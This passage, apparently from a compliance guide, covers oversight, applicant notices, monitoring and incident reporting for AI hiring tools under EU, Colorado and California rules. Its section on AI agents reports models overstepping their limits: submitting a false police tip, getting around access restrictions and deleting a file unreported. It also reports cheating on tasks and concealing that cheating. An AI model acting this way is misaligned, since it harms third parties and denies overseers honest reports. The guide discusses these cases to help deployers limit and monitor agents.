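| All 7,360 rejections | 491 | 110 | 294 |
| A random 10% of rejections | 49 | 11 | 29 |

If an hour of a recruiter's time costs €40, reviewing all the rejections costs about €19,600, or €178 per person rescued at the lower detection rate and €67 at the higher one. Better reviewing conditions can therefore be worth a good deal of money. A second independent reviewer who also spots 30% of errors would raise the combined rate to 51%, because both would miss 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. That would rescue about 77 more people but double the hours. The gain will be smaller if both reviewers see the same misleading score, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

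Reviewers also overturn some correct decisions. If they wrongly advanced 2% of the 6,992 people the tool correctly rejected, they would add about 140 unsuitable applicants to the interview list. At the lower detection rate, more than half of their overrides would be mistakes. The retailer should check whether overrides are correct as well as count them.

The retailer's actual workload is smaller because it has decided not to use the tool for warehouse jobs. For shop and office jobs, the tool rejected 3,960 of 6,000 applicants, and reviewing those rejections takes 264 hours. Mixing in 400 applicants whom the tool advanced brings the total to about 291 hours. Reading all 6,000 applications without the tool would take 400 hours, so the tool saves about 109 hours, or about €4,400 a year. If the licence costs more than that, the retailer needs another reason to use the tool, such as evidence that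 recruiters make better choices with it than without it.

A manager may want to increase the saving by giving recruiters less time per application. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025) reports Green's comment, made about Google's spam protection, that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during oversight work. With a limit of 60 applications a day, the retailer's review would take one recruiter 73 working days. Because applications peak before Christmas, the retailer would need several trained recruiters then.

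### Signs of empty oversight

An override rate near zero is suspicious when the tool is known to make mistakes. If 5% of the tool's rejections are wrong and recruiters overturn only 0.2% of all rejections, they miss at least 96% of the errors. A low rate can be legitimate if the tool has become very accurate, but the retailer needs evidence of that accuracy beyond its recruiters' agreement with the tool.

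Review times can be just as revealing. If a recruiter takes six seconds over a three-page CV, she has not read it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could use time stamps in legal proceedings to look for signs of inattention, since a single decision will rarely prove automation bias. Time stamps are imperfect evidence, because a recruiter can leave an application open while she makes coffee. Other warning signs include:

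- the same sentence pasted as the reason for hundreds of decisions;
- override rates that fall sharply late in the day or in busy months;
- overrides that mostly benefit one sex or nationality;
- recruiters who say they need permission to disagree with the tool;
- reports of faults that nobody answers.

A very high override rate suggests a problem with the tool itself. The retailer might decide in advance that if recruiters overturn more than 10% of rejections for any type of job, it will investigate the tool before continuing to use it for that type of job.

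The most direct check is to plant known errors. The EDPS checklist recommends doing this regularly, as long as it harms neither the reviewers' work nor anyone affected by the decisions. Over several months, the retailer could add 50 fictitious, low-scored applications from clearly suitable people to the queue. If recruiters identify 15 as wrongly scored, they have caught 30% of the planted errors, although with so few cases their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%. Recruiters should know that such tests take place, but not which applications are fictitious.

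If the detection rate is low, the retailer can give recruiters more time, retrain them, or hide the scores until they have decided, and then test again. If the rate stays low, the retailer should stop counting human review as a safeguard in its risk assessment and reconsider whether the tool is acceptable without that safeguard.

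## Notice, explanation and appeal for the people affected

Recruiters will miss some of the tool's mistakes, and the applicant could often spot them. She knows she ran the evening shift for two years, even if her CV calls her a sales assistant. To object, she has to know that the retailer used a tool, what result it produced for her application and whom to ask for a review. The EU, Colorado and California each entitle her to part of this information, at different times.

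### Notice and explanation in the EU

Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The retailer would therefore inform its works council and any staff the tool will assess, such as shop assistants who apply for promotion, before launching the ranking tool. Under Article 26(11), a deployer that uses a system listed in Annex III to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is doing so, including those outside the company. A sentence on the application form would probably be enough, because the article does not require a description of how the tool works.

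Article 86 adds a right to an explanation after the decision. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system (other than one for critical infrastructure) and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. That person must also believe that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she asks, the deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article sets no deadline for the explanation and does not entitle her to a new decision.

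These duties apply only if the tool is high-risk, so the retailer should be ready for them by December 2027, unless its tool is an older design that the Act exempts. Until then, German applicants can rely on the GDPR, which already gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on that right in February 2025, after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which of her data the check had used and how, and that a formula alone was not enough. It suggested describing how different data would have changed the result. For instance, the retailer could tell an applicant that a year of supervising staff would have raised her score from 41 to 58.

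The GDPR also lets people contest a wholly automated decision and have a human intervene. These rights do not cover decisions in which a recruiter genuinely weighed the application. Article 86 of the AI Act covers those decisions, but it gives people only a right to an explanation.

### Labels for emotion recognition, deepfakes and text

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, including to systems that are not high-risk. The European Commission published its non-binding *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* summarises what they mean for deployers.

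A deployer must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or to a system that categorises them by their biometric data. The retailer may not use emotion recognition on its staff. If it used cameras to estimate customers' moods at the checkout, it would need a clear sign or announcement by the time customers came into view, even if it analysed the recordings later.

Deployers must also label deepfakes visibly or audibly. If the retailer's recruitment video features an AI-generated copy of its chief executive, a hidden machine-readable mark is not enough. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical can carry a less intrusive label. AI-generated text needs a label if it informs the public about a matter of public interest, such as a product recall, unless someone has genuinely reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility. Most job adverts would fall outside this rule.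 *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (Angene, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office has launched tools for reporting suspected breaches of the Act.

### Colorado's two notices

Colorado requires one notice before a company uses a covered tool and another after an adverse outcome. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a prominent public notice can satisfy the first duty, so the retailer can put it on its careers page and application form. The deployer must send the second notice within 30 days of the decision to each person who suffers an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or materially worse terms. An employer that does not normally reply to unsuccessful applicants will have to do so if a covered tool materially influenced the rejection.

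*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that Colorado's Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. The rules were not yet final in early December. Under them, the state presumes that an applicant's score or rank materially influenced the decision if the employer looked at it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. It would be simpler for the retailer to send the notice to every rejected Colorado applicant whose score a recruiter saw.

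Staney also reports that a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI has put enforcement on hold. The order dates from April, before Colorado passed the present act. The National Law Review expects that act to make many of xAI's claims moot, so the retailer cannot count on a long delay.

The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the second notice to give specific reasons. An applicant's credit score and length of employment would count as reasons, but "internal standards" would not. If a score was a main reason, the company would have to disclose the number, and if the tool inferred something about the person, the company would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. A deployer that could not explain how the tool influenced the decision would break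 the rule, so a retailer whose vendor cannot give reasons for individual scores could not lawfully let those scores influence rejections.

A rejected applicant can ask for more information about the tool, and the adopted rules give the employer 15 days to answer. Both the August draft and the revised draft of 6 October required the employer to name each source of personal data, such as a particular data broker, school or former employer, and also the source from which a broker had obtained the data. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that deployers cannot trace everything their vendors' suppliers use. The Chamber would prefer that employers identify categories of sources, such as "public records".

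Naming only a category of source is not much help to someone with an error in her file, because she cannot tell which court or agency to ask for a correction. The Chamber's fallback proposal, to name only the source that supplied the data directly, is more reasonable, provided that this source must tell her where it got the data. The retailer should check the adopted text on this point, but it can avoid most of the problem by having the tool use only what applicants submit.

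### Correction and human review in Colorado

Rejected applicants may see the personal data behind the decision and have factual errors corrected. Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) points out that employers do not have to correct opinions, predictions or scores. The October draft did let applicants see their scores, but the Chamber objected that people might use them to work out how a model operates. That would take many scores, and applicants who cannot see their own are unlikely to notice if it is wrong.

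She may also ask for a person to review the decision. The employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to complete the review, and AI "may not assist". The August draft added that, where feasible, the reviewer should be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Managers would not be allowed to steer the reviewer towards a result, and the reply would have to give reasons specific to the applicant's evidence.

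The right to a review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft based this on factors such as the severity of the harm, whether it can be reversed, the size of the company and the cost of the review, and required the company to prove that a review would be unreasonable. Suppose the retailer scores and then rejects 660 Colorado applicants each year, and 80 of them ask for a review. If each review takes an hour at €40 an hour, the total cost would be €3,200 a year, which a large chain would struggle to prove unreasonable.

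The Chamber complained that the October version of these requirements, Rule 8.7, went beyond the statute, which in its view requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility.

One example in the August draft supports EPIC's concern. A shop refuses a customer a store credit card, and she asks for a review. The reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the threshold. In hiring, a reviewer could similarly confirm that the tool had penalised a career gap as designed, without asking whether the applicant could do the job.

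The draft called for a fuller review if the tool had considered the wrong factors or lacked important information. Getting that review therefore depends largely on how well the applicant can describe what went wrong. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argued that people need to be able to identify the grounds of a decision before they can challenge it.

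### A notice for one rejected applicant

Suppose the retailer turns down an applicant for a supervisor's job in Denver. The table compares a notice based on the August draft and the adopted deadlines with one that would not comply.

| Part | Notice that should comply | Notice that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "On 18 May 2027 we decided not to interview you for the post of shift supervisor at our Denver store." | "We will not be taking your application further." |
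| Role of the tool | "An automated system gave your application 41 points out of 100. A recruiter assessed your application before she saw the score, and then considered both." | "We may use technology to support our recruitment." |
| Reasons | "The main reasons were your score and the lack of supervisory experience in your CV. The system inferred from your job titles that you have never supervised staff." | "Other candidates more closely matched our standards." |
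| Data | "The system used only the CV and application form that you sent us on 4 May." | "We use data from various sources, as described in our privacy policy." |
| More information | "Follow the link below for the system's name, version and developer, and the data it uses." | None |
| Rights | "You can see the data we used, correct factual errors and ask for a review by a trained person who took no part in this decision. Use the link or write to the address below. We will confirm a request for review within 10 days and complete the review within 45." | "We cannot discuss individual applications." |

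The failing notice is polite and may be true, but it gives the applicant nothing she could dispute. The other notice shows her that the system misread her job title. Asking for a correction will not help her, because the title on her CV is accurate and she has no right to correct a score. She needs the human review, where she can submit a letter from her former manager confirming that she ran the evening shift.

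The notice also has to match what happened. If recruiters usually see the score first, the second row is false, and the retailer has misled every applicant who received the notice.

### California's notice and opt-out

If the tool replaces human decisions in California, the retailer must give applicants a notice before or when it collects their data. According to Akin Gump's *New California Regulations Regarding Employer Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2025), the notice must include the tool's purpose, how it works, which data affects its output, how the retailer uses that output, and the rights to opt out and to obtain information. The notice must also describe how the retailer will decide about people who opt out, and state that it may not retaliate against anyone for exercising these rights.

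An applicant can later ask what the output was, what logic produced it and how the business used it. The business may withhold trade secrets and information that would enable fraud.

Businesses must normally either offer people at least two ways to opt out or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan explains that, in hiring, a business need not offer either if it uses the tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The retailer would need evidence on both points. The age gap in its own test does not prove unlawful discrimination, but the retailer would be unwise to rely on the exception before finding the cause.

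A Californian may have no right of appeal even if the tool rejected her without anyone reading her application, while a Coloradan can demand a second human review of a decision that a recruiter has already considered.

### Chatbots

A chatbot can harm someone without making a decision about them, for example by encouraging a lonely teenager to depend on it. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, HB 26-1263, applies from 1 January 2027 to operators of conversational AI services for the public. The August draft described an operator as one who both develops and offers such a service, so the act may not cover a company that only licenses a finished chatbot.

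The act exempts some chatbots that keep to a narrow topic. Under the August draft, the exemption could cover a chatbot that checks orders or answers billing questions. Even a menu-based chatbot would qualify only if it could not produce sexual content or hold a conversation about suicide. A shop whose help page runs on a general-purpose language model therefore cannot assume that the exemption applies.

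Operators have several duties, some of which the August draft spelled out:

- **Disclosure.** Adults would see that they are talking to AI at the start of their first conversation each day, at least every three hours in a continuous interaction, and whenever they ask. A permanent label could replace the three-hourly reminder. Minors would always see a label on screen.
- **Age estimation.** Operators could not rely solely on users to state their own age, or make an identity document the only way to prove it. An inconclusive result would not let them treat someone as an adult.
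- **Protection of minors.** Operators must guard against sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence, and offer privacy controls.
- **Self-harm.** Operators must have protocols for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts or talk of harming themselves.
- **Annual report.** Operators must report to the Colorado Attorney General. The draft asked for the number of referrals to crisis services, the total number of conversations and the accuracy of the referrals.

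The total number of conversations matters because 500 referrals could mean careful detection among 10,000 conversations or widespread failure to detect cases among ten million. In the EU, the provider has to make sure people know they are talking to a chatbot. A shop that renames its chatbot "Anna" should still check that customers can see the provider's disclosure.

### Whether people read notices and appeal

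The notice requirements in Colorado and California have not taken effect yet, so the best evidence comes from other fields. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read, and nearly everyone missed a clause requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment. These findings apply mainly to notices given before use, which people see while trying to do something else. People have more reason to read an explanation given after a decision, such as one that has just lost them a job opportunity.

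Appeals are rare even when the stakes are high. The research organisation KFF (2025) found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* that patients or their doctors appealed only about 12% of refusals to approve treatment. Insurers wholly or partly reversed more than 80% of the appealed refusals. Those were probably the stronger cases, so the other refusals may have been wrong less often, but many patients with good grounds evidently never appealed.

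Rejected job applicants may appeal even less often, since they can apply elsewhere. Suppose 33 of the retailer's 660 rejections in Colorado (5%) are wrong. If 12% of the 33 ask for a review and reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see, about three people get another chance and about 30 remain wrongly rejected. Even if half asked, about 20 would remain wrongly rejected.

### Who carries the burden

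Critics see these figures as a reason not to rely on disclosure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that such rules usually fail because they give people more information than they can read and use. Colorado's act is open to this criticism because it omits its predecessor's duty of reasonable care and mandatory risk-management programmes, as Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* notes. The applicant now has to find the error, gather evidence and ask for a review, although the retailer has the data, the staff and the contract with the vendor. People with time and confidence will use these rights most, and they may not be the people who fare worst under the tool.

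Disclosure can reduce harm even when most people ignore it, because it changes what a company must know before it acts. To write the notice for the Denver applicant, the retailer needs a tool that gives reasons for its scores, and someone has to read those reasons. Applicants also learn from the notice that software scored them, and lawyers or regulators can compare notices across many applicants.

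However, an individual notice cannot reveal a difference between groups. The Denver applicant learns that she scored 41, but not that the tool advances younger applicants more often than older ones. Only the retailer, the vendor or an authority with access to the data can find that out, so disclosure is useful in addition to testing but is a poor replacement for it.

The retailer can take some of the burden off applicants by treating each successful appeal as a sign of a possible fault in the tool. If reviewers overturn ten decisions in a year and six involve misread job titles, the retailer should ask the vendor to correct the problem. It should also reread every application the tool marked down for the same reason, including those of people who never appealed.

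## Monitoring, incident reporting and stopping use

A tool that ranked applicants well in March may rank them badly in November, because the vendor has replaced the model or the retailer has started hiring for different jobs. Few rejected applicants appeal, so the retailer cannot rely on appeals to reveal the problem. It has to keep checking the rankings, and it should decide beforehand what would make it stop using the tool.

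### The sequence in Article 26

Article 26(5) and (6) of the AI Act set out what deployers must do once a high-risk system is running. For hiring tools these duties start on 2 December 2027, except for older designs that the Act exempts. In the European Commission's edition, the deployer must:

1. monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, pass information to the provider, which has to monitor its product after sale;
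2. keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them;
3. tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay, if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions;
4. suspend use of the system in that case;
5. report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authority.

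To monitor a system against its instructions, a deployer can use the vendor's manual as a checklist. If the manual warns that accuracy falls on scanned CVs, the retailer should check accuracy on those CVs separately.

The duty to suspend can arise before anyone comes to harm. The Act takes its idea of risk from product safety law, where risk means a danger greater than is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The danger can be to health, safety or fundamental rights. One misread CV would not meet that test, but systematically marking down older applicants probably would. The duty applies once the retailer has reason to think the tool poses such a risk, and the retailer should not wait to find the cause before suspending use.

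Banks, insurers and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law. This provision mentions only monitoring, so a bank should assume that it still has to suspend a risky credit-scoring system and report incidents.

Keeping logs for only six months can leave an incident undiscovered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how one of its models gained unauthorised access to an outside company's system during a test in January 2026. Anthropic discovered this in August, when it assembled old transcripts for an outside evaluator. A company that deleted its logs after six months might never have discovered the access.

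California's civil rights rules already require employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years. EU data protection law, by contrast, lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs them. For its German applicants, the retailer could keep scores, software versions and recruiters' decisions until the deadline for discrimination claims has passed, and delete the CVs sooner. If the logs are on the vendor's servers, the contract should let the retailer export them.

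### What to watch

The retailer can collect much of the evidence without extra work. Its recruiters already read the applications that the tool rejects, before they see the scores. When a recruiter overturns a rejection, she can record why, and a colleague can check whether she was right. A rise in confirmed overrides suggests that the tool has got worse. Complaints are rarer, so three about the same fault in one month deserve an investigation.

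The applicants can change while the tool stays the same. If more people write their CVs with a chatbot, for example, the tool may start to give nearly everyone a similar score. Each month the retailer should compare the new applications with those in its original test, using measures such as the mix of jobs, the languages, the spread of scores and the share of CVs that the tool cannot read. If scanned CVs made up 8% of the test and now make up 20%, the old test results are a poor guide to how the tool performs now.

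The vendor can also change the tool, or the model behind it, without telling anyone. To detect this, the retailer can write 100 fictitious applications and run them through the tool every Monday. If the scores barely move for months and then 30 of them shift by more than ten points, something has changed. The retailer should first run the set several times to learn how much the scores normally vary.

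Reporting faults to the vendor is useful because the vendor sees more cases. A fault that affects one application in 2,000 would affect three of the retailer's 6,000 shop and office applicants in a year, and the retailer might attribute them to chance. A vendor with 200 customers of the same size would see about 600 cases if they reported them.

### How much a sample can reveal

Checking a sample gives less assurance than it seems to. Suppose the retailer checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The retailer can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. When a sample has no errors, dividing 3 by the number of decisions checked gives this limit approximately. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 checks without an error.

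The same arithmetic gives the time needed to notice a fault. Suppose the retailer's customer chatbot gives a wrong answer in 0.5% of conversations and an employee checks 50 conversations a week. The chance that she finds no errors in n checks is 0.995ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 598 checks. She has an even chance of finding an error within three weeks, but needs about 12 weeks for a 95% chance. If the chatbot handles 20,000 conversations a week, it will give about 1,200 wrong answers in those 12 weeks.

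That calculation also assumes she recognises every error in front of her. If she spots only 30% of them, the wait grows from 12 weeks to about 40.

Random samples are particularly weak for small groups. If 240 of the 6,000 applicants have foreign qualifications, a random sample of 50 applications contains about two of theirs. Even if the retailer checked every such application, it would need 15 months to reach 300. It can get an answer sooner by testing the tool on made-up CVs with foreign diplomas, as it did before launch.

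Samples are better at detecting changes in common errors than in rare ones. Suppose recruiters normally overturn 5% of the tool's rejections, or 10 in every 200. If the rate doubled, they would overturn about 20. The retailer could investigate whenever it counts 17 or more in a batch of 200. In any one batch, this rule has about a 79% chance of catching a doubling and a 2% chance of a false alarm when the rate has not changed. Over 13 batches a year, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about one in four, so the retailer would need more evidence than a single count of 17 before abandoning the tool.

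### Reporting a serious incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or event that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A hiring tool could cause such a breach by discriminating against applicants.

It is harder to say when the retailer has "identified" such an incident. A lower selection rate for older applicants may have a lawful explanation, but a court might take years to decide whether it does, so the retailer should not wait for a judgment. If its own analysis suggests that the tool is causing the gap, and the retailer can find no legitimate reason for the difference, it would be safer to report the incident.

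The European Commission published draft guidance and a template for reporting serious AI incidents in September 2025. Businesses had widely criticised the Act's definition of a serious incident as vague (DLA Piper, 2025). The draft is meant to clarify the terms and separate the duties of each company in the supply chain. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the guidance should help deployers as well as providers, although most of it concerns the provider's duty to report under Article 73.

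The consultation closed on 7 November 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected a final version to follow, according to its *European Commission publishes draft guidance*. The guidance still appears to be a draft. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists it as one in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page that already includes the new dates from July 2026. According to that page, the draft also explains how to judge whether the AI system caused the incident and when a provider counts as aware of it.

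According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the template has five sections, including administrative information and data about the system. A deployer can prepare much of this in advance by keeping the vendor's emergency contact, the tool's version number and the authority's address in one file.

If the retailer cannot reach the vendor, Article 73 applies to the retailer with the necessary changes, so the retailer would have to report to the authority itself, within the time limits that normally apply to providers. The report is generally due no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. Developers of the most advanced models must file separate incident reports under other rules.

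An incident may also trigger other duties. For instance, if the tool exposed applicants' CVs to strangers, the retailer might have to notify the data protection authority under the GDPR.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a risky system, but it gives no numbers. The retailer can write its own, before anyone has an interest in explaining away a bad month:

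| What the retailer finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Recruiters overturn 17 or more of 200 rejections | Investigates within a week, while the tool keeps running |
| Recruiters overturn more than 10% of rejections for one type of job | Stops using the tool for that type of job |
| The impact ratio for any group falls below 0.90 over three months, and the gap exceeds two standard errors | Stops using the tool for the jobs concerned |
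| Scores on the fictitious applications shift and the vendor cannot explain why | Stops using the tool until it passes the original test again |
| Evidence suggests unlawful discrimination | Stops using the tool everywhere and notifies the vendor and the authority |

The three-month period in the third row is a compromise. The retailer receives about 1,500 shop and office applications in that time, two-thirds of them from people under 40. If the six-point age gap from its original test returned, it would be about 2.3 standard errors, so the rule would catch it more often than not. With one month's applications, the gap would be only 1.3 standard errors. Waiting a full year would give a clearer answer, but 2,000 older applicants would have gone through the tool by then.

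Stopping use of the tool should be easier than resuming it. The head of compliance and the senior recruiter on duty should each be able to switch it off without asking anyone. Only the audit committee should be able to approve turning it back on, once the vendor has corrected the fault and the tool has passed a new test.

People will hesitate to stop a tool if hiring stops with it. If the retailer had to suspend the tool in November, when 1,000 people apply for shop and office jobs, its recruiters would need about 67 hours to read all the applications, compared with 48 hours to review the tool's decisions. The extra 19 hours or so would cost about €730, so saving time is a weak reason to keep using a suspect tool.

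That fallback is available only if the retailer maintains it. Recruiters must be able to open applications without going through the tool, and they need written criteria for each job. The purchase contract should allow the retailer to suspend use without a penalty. Hiring without the tool for a week each year would show whether these arrangements work and give newer recruiters practice in judging applications unaided.

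In other settings, stopping can be dangerous. A hospital that switches off a poor sepsis alert also loses its correct warnings. The Act's test of reasonable and acceptable risk leaves some room to consider this danger, but Article 26 does not expressly let a deployer keep using a risky system because the alternative is worse. A hospital should therefore arrange a fallback before launch, such as extra checks by nurses, so that it can stop using the alert when the law requires without leaving patients unprotected.

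After stopping the tool, the retailer still has to help the people the fault affected. If the scores shifted after an update on 3 March and the retailer noticed on 24 March, the tool rejected about 230 shop and office applicants in between. Rereading their applications would take about 15 hours. The retailer can use the logs to identify these applications if they record the tool's version.

### AI agents

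An AI agent carries out tasks itself, for instance by opening web pages, filling in forms and sending messages. A recruiter may notice a ranking tool's wrong score before it matters, but an agent may already have sent an email by the time anyone notices its mistake.

In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), groups the cases into four kinds: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past a web tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

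On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form to the Philadelphia police with a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was working through a test in which it invented and performed example tasks on random web pages. On a page about the murder, it claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, more than two months later. They then found that their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

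According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

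A deployer can avoid this kind of gap by listing what an agent may do and blocking everything else. Suppose the retailer uses an agent to arrange interviews. The agent needs to read recruiters' calendars, propose times and draft messages. It does not need to browse the web, delete applications or see salaries, so its account should not permit those actions.

Written instructions are a weaker safeguard than limits on access. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that the strictest instructions against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated under those instructions, and for four models the instructions backfired. Those tasks are very different from interview scheduling, but a company should not expect an instruction in a prompt to prevent an action as reliably as a limit on access would.

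A person should approve any step that the company cannot undo. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. Of these, 622 involve destructive actions, and the project rates 121 as irreversible or critical. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks went well, so the figures cannot show how often agents misbehave. They do suggest putting the approval step before irreversible actions.

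At the retailer, the agent should send rejections only to people a recruiter has already decided to reject. This adds almost no work, because recruiters make that decision anyway. The agent can propose interview times without approval, because anyone can change them later. If the retailer required approval for every small step, recruiters would soon click through the requests without reading them.

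The company also needs a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot edit, because the agent's own account may be false. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took some step to deceive.

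Records help only if somebody reads them in time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check for attempts to escape a test environment, which blocks the flagged action, ends the task and alerts a person. A deployer could use the same approach for simpler rules, such as stopping the agent if it tries to email someone who has not applied for a job. Whoever responds to the alert should then withdraw the agent's access and review any half-finished tasks, since some applicants may have received an invitation that is not in the calendar.

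When a company runs several agents, one agent can also copy another's bad behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so successfully. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A deployer should therefore mark rejected work as wrong and also remove it from any record that its agents share.

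### Choosing a model for an agent

The choice of model makes a large difference to how often agents cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares 20 models by the share of runs in which they cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

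The table combines figures from the tracker with others that the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
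| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass. The test has only 25 scenarios, so a buyer should not read much into the difference between 0.8% and 1.1%, but the difference between 4% and 50% is large enough to matter.

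An agent at the retailer might misbehave more or less often than these percentages suggest, because arranging interviews may offer fewer tempting shortcuts than the test scenarios, or different ones. If the lowest rate applied there, an agent that handled 6,000 tasks a year would cheat in 48 of them, so even the best model in the table needs limited access and approval steps.

Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the retailer needs to know the exact model, not just its developer. It should also check the tracker's results on indirect prompt injection, which it tested for before launch by hiding an instruction in a CV.

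## How regulators and courts judge a deployer's care

A company's test results, override records and decisions to stop using a tool can become evidence if a regulator or an injured person challenges the company. Few cases have progressed far enough to show how much care is sufficient. The most detailed account comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In December 2023, it brought a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters.

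### What Rite Aid failed to do

The FTC's complaint (2023) describes a system that Rite Aid obtained from two vendors. Cameras compared the faces of people entering a store with a database of at least tens of thousands of people the company suspected of theft or other wrongdoing. When the software found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones, usually with an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave. The software also calculated a confidence score for each match, but the alerts generally omitted it. Rite Aid used the technology in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020, according to the FTC's announcement of the case.

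The system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, it generated more than 900 alerts across over 130 stores for a single database entry. Between December 2019 and July 2020, more than 2,000 alerts came too soon after an alert for the same entry in a distant city for one person to have plausibly caused both.

Employees responded to these alerts by following customers, searching them, accusing them of theft in front of their families and calling the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another case they called the police on a Black woman whom the software had matched with a photograph of someone employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Some people had to leave without the medicine they had come to buy.

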